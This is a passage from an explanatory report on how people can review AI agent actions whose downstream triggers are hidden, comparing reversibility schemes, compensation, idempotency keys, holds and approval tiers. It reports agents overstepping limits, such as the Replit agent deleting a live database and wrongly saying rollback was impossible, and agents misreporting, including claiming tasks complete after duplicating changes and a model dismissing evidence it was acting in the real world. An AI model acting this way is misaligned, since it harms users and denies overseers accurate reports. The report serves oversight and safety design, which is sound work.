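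Anthropic's July report describes only one of the 15 systems, a security company's scanner that routinely installs packages to check them. The model had not targeted the company and didn't know it existed. In a fuller September assessment, Anthropic said it believed all 15 systems belonged to security vendors deliberately scanning new packages. Most or all of the runs were therefore probably automatic, but this is Anthropic's inference, and neither report establishes for each system whether a person started the installation.

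The direct-change answer implies that the model published one package and did nothing to the 15 systems, which is hard to accept. The but-for answer counts all 15 runs as the model's effects. The foreseeability answer does too, as long as only the kind of effect has to be foreseeable, and not which systems it would reach. Nobody could have listed the 15 systems beforehand, but the model published the package so that a system outside its control would run it.

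The model's beliefs make foreseeability harder to apply. In July, Anthropic said the model had believed it was in a simulation. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the model's reasoning was biased and that the model had dismissed considerable evidence that the internet was real. A test based only on the model's beliefs would let it escape responsibility by dismissing such evidence. The legal standard of what a reasonable person would have foreseen avoids this problem.

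## Undoing an action after other systems have responded

The finance reviewer approved the 40 closures partly because the screen labeled them "can be set back". Many review rules work the same way and let an agent take reversible actions without asking. But the reviewer needs to know whether anyone could reverse the call's consequences as well as the call itself, and that depends on what other systems do after the call.

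### Reversible calls with irreversible consequences

*Revisable by Design* (2026) gives a typical definition, in which an action is reversible if a second action can restore the world to its state before the first. The paper treats a task's reversibility as a property of the agent's tools that is known before the task starts.

An agent can reopen an account it has closed, which sets the status field back to "active". But reopening doesn't restore the account's standing order, because the ordering system has a rule for closures and none for reopenings. Closing such an account is therefore not reversible under a literal reading of the definition. It is a mistake to label the tool reversible before knowing what a particular company has connected to it.

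Other schemes also label reversibility by type of action. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists updates to a customer database as "reversible", and the supplier accounts would probably fall in the same class. It does take time limits into account elsewhere, rating a trade within its cancellation window as partially reversible.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that looks for a way to undo each action before it runs. A person first records which tools reverse which others, how much each reversal loses, and which tools have external side effects. The gate then scores the best undo sequence from 0 to 1 by its weakest step and blocks the action if the score is below 0.80. If that person doesn't know about the webhook, reopening an account counts as an exact reversal and the gate allows the closures. If they record an external side effect for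 closing accounts, every closure scores 0 and is blocked, including those of the 28 accounts without a standing order. In simulated customer service, the gate improved task scores in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and domain, and those scores don't directly measure prevented harm.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, come closer to judging consequences. Their suggested policy lets an agent make a "restorable" change and report it afterwards, but only if the change meets three requirements:

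1. Somebody has recorded the earlier state in full.
2. The agent can write that state back without anyone else's help.
3. No outside party has seen, received or acted on the change.

The supplier accounts fail the third requirement once the smart contract charges a fee. A reviewer could miss this because the scheme excludes incidental notifications when classifying a change, and a webhook looks like one. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that reviewers need clearer guidance on which notifications count as incidental, and that their experiments don't show how well the scheme handles hidden downstream automation.

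### The undo deadline

A more useful measure is the undo deadline, which is the moment when the first irreversible downstream effect occurs. If an action's downstream effects occur at times t₁, t₂ and so on, the deadline is the earliest of these times at which the effect is one that nobody can reverse. Suppose the agent closes the accounts at 15:00 and the fees follow ten seconds later:

| What changes | When | Can the company reverse it? |
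|---|---|---|
| 40 status fields | 15:00:00 | Yes, at any time |
| 12 standing orders | 15:00:05 | Only if the suppliers agree to reinstate them |
| 6,000 euros in fees | 15:00:10 | Perhaps never |
| 40 sets of documents | 02:00 | Not after the deletion, unless there is a backup |

If nobody can recover the fees, the undo deadline for the whole action is 15:00:10. For the 28 accounts without standing orders, the deadline is 02:00. A screen showing "fully reversible for ten seconds" would have given the reviewer a very different impression from one showing "can be set back".

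Undoing the action can still be worthwhile after the deadline. Reopening the accounts that evening wouldn't recover the fees, but it would save the documents.

A reviewer who knows only some of the triggers can calculate a deadline from those, but the true deadline may be earlier. Learning about another trigger can make the calculated deadline earlier, but never later. The finance reviewer knew of no triggers, so the closures seemed to have no deadline.

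Reopening the accounts can also set off other systems. A company rule requests a tax form whenever a new account opens, so if the database treats reopened accounts as new, 40 suppliers will receive a request. Restoring old data can also erase newer work. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests on text files, restoring a saved copy erased a later edit every time. Merging the two versions preserved the later edit if it was in a separate paragraph. If both edits had changed the same line, the merging program left the file unchanged. The company would likewise lose a colleague's 17:00 correction to a bank detail if it restored complete account records from 14:59.

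### Compensation and sagas

Database researchers have worked on this problem since the 1970s. A transaction is a group of changes that either all take effect or all fail. Until a transaction commits, or becomes final, the database can roll it back and leave no trace. Gray explains in *The Transaction Concept* (1981) that after a transaction commits, only a further transaction can alter its effects. For example, a company that has underpaid someone makes a second payment. This is called compensation, a later action meant to cancel the effect of an earlier one.

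Gray's main example is a travel agent who books flights, a car and a hotel for a customer. Each booking is a completed transaction with a different company, so if the customer cancels the trip, the travel agent can't erase the bookings and has to cancel them one by one. Gray proposed that each completed step should leave a record of how to compensate for it. If all else failed, the compensation could be a message to a person saying, "Help, I can't handle this". Nobody can undo what Gray called "real" actions, such as dispensing cash, so he said a system must delay them until the transaction commits.

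In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem developed these ideas into a model they called a saga. *ACTA* (Chrysanthis and Ramamritham, 1992) describes a saga as a set of fairly independent transactions, each of which can commit before the saga as a whole does. If the saga then fails, compensating transactions cancel the effects of the steps that have already committed.

Suppose the clean-up is a saga with three steps: close the accounts (T₁), move their documents to the original accounts (T₂) and update the supplier directory (T₃). If T₃ fails, the system runs the compensations for the first two steps, usually in reverse order:

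T₁, T₂, C₂, C₁

The compensating transaction C₂ moves the documents back, and C₁ reopens the accounts. But cancelling the orders wasn't a step in this saga, so the saga has no compensating transaction for it.

Unlike a rollback, compensation may also leave a system in a different state from the one it started in. Colombo and Pace point out in *Recovery within Long Running Transactions* that an account with a transfer out and a transfer back is not the same as an account with no transfers, even if nobody charges a fee. They also describe a customer who cancels a bookshop order after the shop has arranged delivery. The compensation first checks whether the shipment can still be stopped, and if it can't, the customer gets an apology. The programmers could write that check because they knew about the shipment.

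*A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) presents compensation as a way to avoid cascading aborts, in which undoing one transaction forces the database to undo others that used its results. This is an advantage when there was nothing wrong with the other transactions. But in the supplier company, the cancelled orders, fees and deletions were all based on the closures, so the company would want to undo them too.

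Some designs now apply compensation to AI agents. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) requires a compensation for every action with side effects, and explicit authorisation for actions that nothing can compensate. A company could meet the first requirement by listing "reopen the account" and still have no plan for the orders. Most research on agents includes no rollback mechanism. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over time, found one in only 27 of the 435 works it classified, or about 6%.

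### Effect histories and their anomalies

Trofimov and Novikov, who also carried out the census of tool hints, describe these failures precisely using an effect history, which lists what happened in the world separately from what the agent's runtime observed. The runtime is the software that carries out the agent's calls, and it may be unable to determine whether a call succeeded.

They define eight anomalies, which are patterns that leave outside systems inconsistent with how the task ended, or risk doing so. Four of them are especially relevant to triggers:

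- Uncompensated residue: an effect survives although its task was abandoned. An agent with a budget of 1,500 euros books a flight for 900 and a hotel for 700 at the same time. It abandons the trip and cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable.
- Premature externalization: an effect reaches the outside world before the task's outcome is settled. A company sends a job offer while approval is pending, and then a manager refuses approval.
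- Contaminated speculation: a completed step relies on one that is later withdrawn. One branch of a task reserves a meeting room, and another sends invitations that name it. The first branch is then cancelled and the room released, but the invitations have already gone out.
- Phantom compensation: someone reverses an effect, but an outside party's reaction to it remains. A supplier acts on an offer that the company later withdraws.

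Sending an effect out early can be necessary. An agent that negotiates for a user, for example, has to make an offer before it can learn how the other side will respond. Trofimov and Novikov therefore count premature externalization as a violation only if the runtime guarantees that it will hold back effects that may not be kept.

The cancelled orders are a case of phantom compensation. In Trofimov and Novikov's notation, the history for one account is:

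| Event | Meaning |
|---|---|
| attempt(a, close_account) | The agent calls the tool |
| externalize(a, e) | The account closes; this is effect e |
| externalize_ext(P, x) | The ordering system, P, cancels the order; this is effect x |
| dep(x ← e) | The cancellation happened because of the closure |
| cmp(c, a) | The company issues a compensation, c, for the agent's call |
| neutralizes(c, e) | The account is active again |
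| survives(x) | The order is still cancelled |

The ordering system belongs to the company, but it is effectively external to the runtime, because the runtime didn't issue the cancellation and has no compensating action for it. A log of the agent's calls would show a closure and a successful reopening, so nothing would appear to need fixing.

### What no runtime can guarantee

Trofimov and Novikov set out four limits that apply when a runtime can call a tool but gets no further help from it:

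1. If a call's outcome is unclear and the tool offers no way to settle it, every way of finishing the task carries a risk. Repeating the call may duplicate the effect, and assuming success may leave a required effect missing. A refund may repay a charge that never happened, while giving up may leave a real charge in place. Waiting avoids these risks, but the task stays unfinished.
2. If two agents make irreversible changes to the same thing and the order matters, there is no general way to repair the result afterwards. Something has to control the order beforehand.
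3. Once an outside party has seen an effect and acted on it, withdrawing the effect doesn't withdraw the reaction.
4. A runtime can't make irreversible changes through several tools as a single all-or-nothing step. It may crash after the first, so the tools themselves have to take part in a joint commit.

These limits follow from the model's definitions, though formal proofs are still to come. The third limit matters most for triggers because better compensation can't overcome it. The only general remedy is to control who can observe an effect and when, before anyone reacts to it.

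Trofimov and Novikov also compared six agent runtimes with their catalogue. The table shows which of the four anomalies each one aims to prevent, based on its stated coverage and not on proven guarantees:

| Runtime | Residue | Premature effects | Reliance on withdrawn steps | Outside reactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACRFence | No | No | No | No |
| RAC | Partly | No | No | No |
| Atomix | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
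| Cordon | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| CoAgent | No | No | No | No |
| Shepherd | No | No | No | No |

ACRFence and CoAgent mainly address other anomalies, and Shepherd labels effects by how reversible they are but makes no guarantees. None of the six controls how outside systems respond.

The third limit is less strict inside a single company. The ordering team could write a rule that restores an order when its account reopens, and the runtime would not need any information about the rule. But a rule like this could not make a supplier take back goods it has since sold to another customer.

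### Retries that repeat the effects

Undoing the damage can also go wrong. Suppose the company reopens the accounts and asks the agent to place the twelve orders again, but one call times out. If that call did go through and the agent repeats it, the supplier receives the same order twice, and any trigger that responds to a new order runs twice.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested how often agents make this mistake. He built a simulation of six services, including billing, email and software deployment, and gave agents tasks such as charging customers for an invoice. The simulation introduced faults into particular calls and recorded every change that took effect. He ran 25,930 trials with nine models. The tasks normally ended with an instruction to do everything exactly once.

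In the simplest fault, a call took effect but its reply was lost. The most capable models usually checked before trying again, and they duplicated the change in only 0.5% of trials. They duplicated it in 56% of trials when the first call was delayed and took effect later, and in 74% when the network delivered the same call twice.

If a call times out and a check finds no sign of the change, the agent can't tell whether the call has failed for good or is still on its way. An agent that always finishes the task must repeat the call in case the first one failed. If the first call was only delayed, and the delay is long enough, both calls will take effect. Li proves that no method based only on checking can avoid this without a known limit on the delay.

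Waiting before checking works when there is a known limit on how long a delayed call can take. When every delayed call took effect after 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking produced exactly one change per request in 99% of trials. A one-hour wait did so in only 84% of trials when delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours.

The better remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that the agent attaches to a call. The service carries out each label at most once, so the agent can safely repeat the call with the same label. Li compared services that mostly lacked keys with versions that accepted them for every change that wasn't already safe to repeat. These are the shares of trials with a duplicate, for four models combined:

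| What happened to the first call | Few services accept keys | Keys available throughout |
|---|---|---|
| It took effect, but the reply was lost | 9% | 4% |
| It took effect, but the server reported an error | 21% | 6% |
| It took effect after a delay | 61% | 9% |
| Half of a batch took effect | 25% | 0% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% | 7% |

The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first call without a key or changed the key when they retried. Software that repeats failed calls automatically, before the model sees the error, cut the share of trials with exactly one change per request from 72% to 50%.

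Li used simulated services and counted duplicated changes, but not the triggers they might set off. A trigger that responds to each new record would presumably respond to a duplicate too. If the company placed all twelve orders twice and then cancelled the extra ones, the smart contract could charge another 6,000 euros. Closing the accounts was safer to repeat, but a webhook that fires on every write, not only on status changes, would still resend its message.

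An idempotency key on the agent's call prevents only that call from being processed twice. The sender of a webhook may also retry, so the receiving system needs its own way to detect a message it has already handled.

### Repair by agreement

Calling the fees irreversible may seem too pessimistic. Nobody can reverse the smart contract's charge, but if the money went to the suppliers, they can return it in a new payment. They can also reinstate the orders, and the IT department may have a backup of the documents. People correct mistakes like this every day, and Gray included legal redress among the ways to correct a bad transaction. If a few phone calls would fix everything, a reviewer has less reason to delay an action because its undo deadline is short.

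That argument works well for many small mistakes, but it depends on somebody preparing before the action. Files that nobody has copied are gone once the nightly job deletes them. In *Remediation*, Vanlightly recommends logging each operation before applying it, keeping old versions of data and making secure backups. He describes how an agent on Replit, a programming platform, deleted Jason Lemkin's live database and told him that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and got his data back. But a backup has to be stored where the action can't delete it. At PocketOS, a single call deleted both the data and the backups.

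Someone also has to find out what needs repairing. In Li's main experiment, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the 1,279 trials in which they had duplicated a change, so a person who relied on their reports would have had no reason to check. The agent also can't always make the repair itself. In another of Vanlightly's examples, Google's Gemini command-line agent tried to create a folder, didn't notice that the command had failed, and destroyed a user's files by moving them to the nonexistent folder. When the user asked it to reverse the operation, it looked for the files in that folder.

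Finally, the other party has to agree, and it is easier to settle the terms before anything goes wrong. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (2026) proposes posting collateral in advance to pay for damage that can be measured using agreed evidence. It excludes data leaks, irreversible transfers and physical effects, because nobody can credibly reverse them or cap the loss beforehand. The supplier company could get some of the same protection from a contract clause that refunds the fee if it reports a mistaken cancellation within a day.

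Without such a clause, the finance reviewer would depend on the goodwill of up to twelve suppliers. Waghmare and Sufi class a change as "hard to recover" if reversing it needs another person or an outside process, and their policy has the agent ask before each such change. Judged by its consequences, closing the twelve accounts with standing orders would be at least "hard to recover", even if every supplier would probably have agreed to help.

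## Ways to review an action whose triggers are unseen

The finance reviewer has no list of the company's triggers, can't rely on a model to guess them, and would have only ten seconds after the closures to undo them before the first fee. A company can still organise its reviews so that an unseen trigger does less damage. Seven designs for this differ mainly in what somebody has to know beforehand:

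| Design | What somebody has to know first | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stop triggers from firing on agents' changes | Which changes came from an agent | Useful triggers stop too |
| Hold effects for a set time | Where to put the hold | Urgent changes wait as well |
| Treat an unknown trigger list as high risk | Each system's rules, or that nobody has listed them | Compiling the lists, and many approvals until they exist |
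| Review again where an effect enters another system | Why the agent made the original change | Every system has to read and pass on a record |
| Limit the size and speed of changes | How large a loss is acceptable | Big jobs take longer, and some damage still happens |
| Watch until the longest schedule has run | The longest schedule | Days or months of monitoring |
| Give one owner the downstream checks | Who has authority over all the systems involved | The owner's time |

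### Stopping triggers from firing on an agent's changes

GitHub applies the first design to its build pipelines, which it calls workflows. A workflow can change a repository with a token that GitHub issues for that run. According to GitHub, most events caused by this token start no new workflows, which prevents a workflow from triggering itself endlessly. The exceptions are events meant only to start a workflow and certain changes to pull requests, which are proposals to merge code into a project. When a workflow opens, reopens or adds code to a pull request, the workflows that respond wait until a person with write access approves them.

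A similar rule covers GitHub's coding agent, Copilot. By default, no workflow runs on code that Copilot adds to a pull request until a person clicks a button to allow it. GitHub warns that without this step, unreviewed code could gain write access to the repository or reach its stored secrets. The person sees the agent's change before deciding separately whether anything may act on it. In June, GitHub (2026) released a public preview of a feature that lets administrators list which people and programs, including Copilot, may start workflows and which events may trigger them.

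A company can stop an agent's actions from setting off triggers without knowing what those triggers do, but this blocks the useful ones too. Pull requests from GitHub's own automation account, for example, used to be unable to run tests, because tests are workflows. GitHub's *Bot-created pull requests can run workflows if approved* (2026) acknowledges that people could therefore merge untested code by accident. The tests now run once somebody approves them. A workflow can also get around the block by using a stored token.

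At the supplier company, the webhook's message would have to name the account that made the change, and the ordering system would have to ignore closures made by the agent. The twelve orders would then stay open, and the company would pay no fees. But the nightly job would still delete all 40 sets of documents, because it checks only an account's status. If the agent later closed the account of a supplier that really had gone out of business, that supplier's orders would also stay open.

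### Holding effects for a set time

Deleting an encryption key makes any data that depends on it permanently unreadable, and AWS's key service keeps no record of what that data is. AWS therefore requires a waiting period of 7 to 30 days, with 30 as the default. During that time nobody can use the key, an alarm can report any attempt to use it, and the owner can cancel the deletion.

The hold works because it disables the key immediately but keeps it recoverable. If a forgotten program needs the key, the program fails while the key can still be restored. If the hold only postponed the deletion, the program would keep running normally until the key was permanently gone.

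Some uses of a key still go undetected. With certain keys, outsiders can encrypt data with the public half without contacting AWS. They get no warning of the deletion, and nobody can decrypt data they encrypt after it. A program that runs once a year might also not try to use the key within 30 days.

The supplier company could copy this with a "suspended" status that blocks deliveries without setting off any of the three triggers. If a standing order delivers monthly, its next delivery would fail within about a month and somebody would ask why. If it delivers quarterly, a 30-day hold has only about a one-in-three chance of blocking a delivery. A blocked delivery would arrive late, but that is usually better than a cancelled order and a fee.

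The ordering system could instead hold each cancellation for a day and show the queue to the ordering team. This would not cause any missed deliveries, but it would work only if somebody read the queue.

Holds can also be selective. In public repositories, GitHub (2026) now holds workflow runs that look malicious until a collaborator approves them. This avoids delaying ordinary work, but a similar filter would have let the supplier closures through because nothing about them was suspicious.

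### Treating an unknown trigger list as high risk

A company could require every tool an agent uses to come with a list of the triggers connected to it. If somebody had looked for triggers and found none, the tool would still come with an empty list. If a tool had no list, the company would treat any action taken with it as high risk, because nobody would know what the action might trigger.

This would correct a weakness in the usual way of sorting actions. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends three tiers:

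- Autonomous: low-risk, reversible actions go ahead without review.
- Notify: medium-risk actions go ahead, and an operator hears about them.
- Approve: high-risk or irreversible actions wait for a person.

AWS argues against treating every action alike, because doing so either greatly slows routine work or lets a serious decision through without proper review. But if the supplier closures were judged by the call alone, they would probably fall in the autonomous tier, and the finance reviewer would never see them. The extra rule would move them to the approve tier because the list is missing.

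AWS also says that an approval request should include an impact assessment, and that an unanswered request should go to a second reviewer or fall back to a safe default. For the supplier accounts, an accurate assessment would say that the triggers are unknown. The reviewer would then have to ask the ordering team and whoever runs the document store for a list of triggers, since approving without it would leave the risk unchanged.

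Two research designs use a similar principle for agents that act on stored memories. *SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) lets an agent act only if the action is safe in every version of the world that is plausible given its evidence. Otherwise the agent runs a low-impact test or takes a cautious fallback action. Akewar and Ranjan show that this keeps the chance of an unsafe approved action below a chosen level if the set of plausible worlds is well calibrated. But if none of those worlds contains the webhook, closing the accounts looks safe in all of them. The guard in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) blocks an action when a premise is unknown and no available check can verify it. "Nothing else responds to this status field" would often be such a premise.

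The lists should come from the people who run each system. In a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, *How should coding agents enforce approval boundaries*, one participant distrusts any estimate of an action's reach because the system under review produces it. The participant prefers to limit the reach in advance, for example with credentials that don't work on live systems. This is good advice for the agent's own calls, but it helps less with triggers, which usually run with their own permissions.

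The same participant warns that approval stops working as a check once people click "allow always" out of habit. This is the main danger at the start, when hardly any tool has a list and nearly every action needs approval. A company could reduce it by starting with the few tools its agents use most. A trial mode would also help, like the one in GitHub's new workflow rules, which shows administrators what a rule would block before it takes effect and what is currently firing.

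### A second review where an effect enters another system

The ordering system receives the same message whether a supplier has gone bankrupt or an employee is tidying up duplicates, but it should cancel the orders only in the first case. *Cordon* (2026), which describes one of the agent runtimes that Trofimov and Novikov compared, states the general problem formally. If a check can't distinguish an acceptable sequence of events from an unacceptable one, it can't reliably decide whether an effect should go ahead.

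The fourth design would add the missing information to the message as a record of the original action, such as "closed as a duplicate; supplier still active; approval covers the status change only". The ordering system would hold the cancellations and refer them to its own reviewer, who knows what a standing order is worth.

AWS already sends a small record of this kind with events in Lambda, its service for running short programs when something happens. In AWS's example, the record contains a code identifying one program and the number 5, because the same chain of events has already run that program five times. After about 16 runs, Lambda stops the next one and notifies the owner. Lambda can use the record to stop an endless loop, but the record doesn't include a reason for the original change, so Lambda would let a short chain like the one at the supplier company finish.

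The record also has to reach every system in the chain. According to AWS's *Use Lambda recursive loop detection to prevent infinite loops*, Lambda can't detect a loop that passes through an unsupported service such as DynamoDB. A webhook to another company would cause the same problem unless that company agreed to read the record and pass it on. For the nightly job, somebody would have to store the reason beside the account's status and change the job to skip duplicates.

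Checking at the boundary also helps with approvals that go out of date. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes authorising each effect when it happens, instead of approving the whole plan once. Each permission covers one exact effect, works once, and lapses if the relevant data or policy changes before it is used. A thirteenth standing order, attached after the approval, would cancel the permission if the company had counted standing orders as relevant data.

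In *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much the timing of checks matters. In 36 trials on a real database, a second program changed the data after the last check and before the agent's write. Every policy that relied on models checking beforehand made the same 12 unsafe changes. A guard that rechecked every condition inside the same transaction as the write made no unsafe changes in these trials or in the other 180.

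A full guard is best when one database holds all the relevant facts. The supplier database doesn't hold the standing orders, so it can't check them in the same transaction as the closure. The ordering system can, which is another reason to put the second check there.

### Smaller and slower changes

Limiting the size of a change works even when nobody knows what the triggers are. Suppose the agent closes a few of the 40 accounts, chosen at random, and waits until the next morning before closing the rest:

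| Accounts closed first | Chance that at least one holds a standing order | Average number of orders cancelled | Average fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.3 | 150 euros |
| 5 | 85% | 1.5 | 750 euros |
| 10 | 98% | 3 | 1,500 euros |

Closing five accounts as a trial would probably reveal the problem with about an eighth of the harm of closing them all. The trial would still lose five sets of documents, so the company should copy those first. Somebody also has to check the ordering system's log, because the supplier database will show five successful closures.

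A rate limit slows a job so that people have time to notice a problem. A circuit breaker stops the job when something unusual happens. The ordering system could pause after three cancellations from the same source within an hour. This would save nine of the twelve orders and keep the fees to 1,500 euros. But it would also pause legitimate cancellations if a group of related suppliers went bankrupt together.

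Small trials miss effects that appear only at full scale, like the liquidations in the loan example. They also miss effects that appear only with particular data, like the crash that did not show up during Google's regional release.

### Watching until the last schedule has run

The company could watch for effects until every job that might act on closed accounts has run, which could take from a day to a year. Somebody has to know the longest schedule, so this design needs at least part of the list that the third design requires.

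Alerts can also arrive after the effects. When AWS Lambda stops a loop, the email alert can take up to 3.5 hours to arrive, and AWS sends at most one a day for each program. A count of the stopped runs appears immediately, but only people who monitor it will see it.

If the agent cleaned up all 40 supplier accounts at once, watching them until after 02:00 would only confirm that the documents had gone. If it cleaned up five accounts first as a trial, the company would learn about the deletion while the other 35 sets of documents still existed. However, a trial has to last as long as the schedule it tests for. With a monthly job, the company would wait a month to finish a clean-up that takes the agent a few seconds.

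### Obligations left after safe actions

Harm can also come from a step the agent leaves out. Before closing the duplicate accounts, it should have moved their standing orders and documents to the original accounts. A reviewer who checks only whether each proposed action is allowed would not notice the missing step.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*, call such missing steps obligations. In one of their examples, an agent added a "remember me" option to a website's login and passed the tests, but never made the server reject expired sessions, so an old login could keep working indefinitely.

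They first examined coding runs that passed the functional tests and had a model label the cause of each security failure. With GLM-5.3, 56.92% of these runs left an obligation unfulfilled and 30.00% contained a forbidden action. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the figures were 45.60% and 33.52%. Some runs had both problems.

Feng and colleagues then gave 14 models 240 recorded runs, half of which had at least one unfulfilled obligation. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, found 48.97% of the unfulfilled obligations. No model gave a complete and correct list in more than 10% of the runs that had unfulfilled obligations. The three models built as safety guards found at most 5.60%, probably because their training concentrated on forbidden actions. A guard that the researchers trained for this purpose found 57.52%.

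Obligations that arose early were harder to find. Five of the models found an average of 42.82% of obligations when at most four actions followed the earliest one, but 25.48% when more than 16 did. An agent that closes accounts at the start of a long job is therefore more likely to miss an obligation that closing them created.

When an agent tried to finish a task, the trained guard's warnings listed what it still had to do. These warnings raised the share of 186 coding tasks with a working and secure result from 6.5% to 15.1%. Asking the agent to recheck its work raised the share to 8.1%. Most of the remaining failures were tasks where the code didn't work in the first place.

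For the supplier accounts, a warning at the end of the job would come too late to save the standing orders, because the ordering system cancels them within seconds. It would come in time to save the documents if the agent finished in the afternoon. A guard with general knowledge about duplicate records might suggest moving the documents, even without knowing that the nightly job exists. But the study covers only coding and computer administration, so it is weak evidence of how often a guard would suggest this in an office.

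### One owner for the downstream checks

In the supplier company, the finance reviewer can assume that the ordering team protects its orders, while the ordering team assumes that finance closes accounts for good reasons. People do less about a problem when others could deal with it too, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern among AI agents. In their main task, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. A single agent tended to favour catching cases, while a team of one project manager and eight coders, all running the same model, often favoured cost. With Claude Mythos Preview, the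 team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, and only 1 to 5 with two less capable models.

Agents in teams tested the complete program less often, noticed missed patients less often, and were less likely to fix the problem when they did notice. To measure how much this mattered, the researchers compared set-ups before and after accounting for those three behaviours:

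| Set-up | Extra cases caught, compared with the ordinary team | Still unexplained after accounting for testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 points | 3.9 points |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 points | 3.2 points |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 points | 6.4 points |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 points | 14.4 points |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 points | 12.0 points |

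The safety lead was one coder who was responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any file. The document set out the safety requirements in writing, and it seems to have made the agents more cautious without making them test more. Using the safety lead and the document together was the most reliable remedy. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety didn't reliably help either.

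This supports Sagan's warning about relying on several guards, and it suggests that the lead's authority matters as well as the title. But all the models came from Anthropic, and the evidence was weaker in a second task, building a news recommender. In that task, the team's gap was smallest with Mythos Preview, and the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. The agents also shared one set of files, whereas an owner at the supplier company would have to deal with several departments.

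That owner would need permission to pause the webhook and suspend the nightly job, and a short written rule such as "closing a duplicate must not cancel orders or delete records". Before the agent closed anything, the owner would ask both system teams what the word "closed" triggers in their systems. If the teams knew, this would save all twelve orders and 40 sets of documents. The design fails if the owner is away, has too many requests to read, or asks a team that has forgotten its rule.

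### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose an action is worth 200 euros to the company, but there is a 2% chance that it has an unseen trigger, which would cost 50,000 euros. Acting without a check is worth 200 − 0.02 × 50,000 = −800 euros on average, so doing nothing is better.

Now suppose a check costs 100 and finds a share *d* of such triggers. If it finds one, the company doesn't act. If it finds nothing, the company goes ahead. The expected value is:

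−100 + (1 − 0.02*d*) × 200 − 0.02 × (1 − *d*) × 50,000 = −900 + 996*d*

The first term is the cost of the check, the second is the value of the action when it goes ahead, and the third is the loss from triggers that the check misses. Doing nothing is worth zero, so the check is worth doing only if 996*d* is more than 900, which means it has to find at least 90.4% of the triggers.

A weaker check that finds half the triggers raises the expected value from −800 to −402, but this improvement doesn't make the check worthwhile, because the company would lose less by not making the agent's change at all.

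The required share depends heavily on the 2%. If *p* is the chance of an unseen trigger, the check beats doing nothing when:

*d* > (50,000*p* − 100) / 49,800*p*

When *p* is below 0.4%, acting without a check is better than doing nothing, so the check has to be better than acting without one. This requires *d* > 100 / (49,800*p*).

| Chance of an unseen trigger | Value of acting without a check | Best choice without a check | Share of triggers the check must find |
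|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | +100 | Act | Even a perfect check doesn't pay |
| 0.3% | +50 | Act | 67% |
| 0.4% | 0 | Either | 50% |
| 1% | −300 | Don't act | 80% |
| 2% | −800 | Don't act | 90% |
| 5% | −2,300 | Don't act | 96% |

A mediocre check is most useful when triggers are neither very rare nor common, because the choice between acting and not acting is then close. If triggers are very rare, the check's drawbacks outweigh its benefits, and if they are common, it misses too many of them.

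The company probably won't know which row it is in. If it has taken *n* similar actions with no harm, then by a common rule of thumb it can be 95% confident that the chance of harm is below 3/*n*. It would need about 750 harmless actions, all similar to the next one, to be that confident that the chance is below 0.4%.

Experiments by Zheng and colleagues suggest that 90% is a demanding standard. Pairs of small models checked proposed changes in simulated company systems, and a change went ahead only if both models approved it. When two different models read the same possibly outdated data, they approved 62.9% of the unsafe proposals and stopped about 37%. When one of the two read an independent source, they approved 22.9% and stopped about 77%. With the figures above, the check using shared data would be worth about −530 euros, and the check using an independent source about −130 euros.

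The dangers in that study were mostly outdated records, and larger models might do better. Still, switching to an independent source reduced wrong approvals by 41 percentage points, compared with 11 for switching to a different model. Checking the ordering system would probably help the finance reviewer more than a second opinion on the same screen. But the checker has to be able to understand the source. In a separate test with financial tables, where the small models performed badly, an independent source brought no improvement.

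The company can also limit the loss. If having the agent work in small batches cuts the worst loss from 50,000 to 5,000 euros, acting without a check is worth 200 − 0.02 × 5,000 = 100 euros. Even a perfect check would then add only 96 euros, less than it costs. Working in batches is the better choice if the extra time costs less than 100 euros.

### The loss of speed

Companies automate these systems so that changes take seconds, but most of the seven designs bring back waiting or human approval. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) acknowledges that approval delays the test results developers need to judge Copilot's work. GitHub still requires approval by default, but administrators can now turn the requirement off.

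Zheng and colleagues measured the trade-off on their simulated tasks, many of which contained a fault on purpose:

| Policy | Tasks with an unsafe change | Tasks handled safely without a person | Tasks sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry out everything | 44.2% | 55.7% | 0% |
| Two models, one with an independent source | 10.1% | 27.5% | 0% |
| A database guard, then an independent source | 0.8% | 31.4% | 56.2% |
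| A different check depending on the circumstances | 1.9% | 38.2% | 31.4% |
| Send everything to a person | 0% | 0% | 99.9% |

Choosing the check to suit the case kept unsafe changes rare while sending far fewer tasks to a person than the strictest automatic policy did. It worked less well on new kinds of fault, where unsafe changes rose to as much as 26%. The automatic checks were quick in tests on a real database, where guards took milliseconds and a pair of models took about six seconds. Nearly all of the delay would come from waiting for people.

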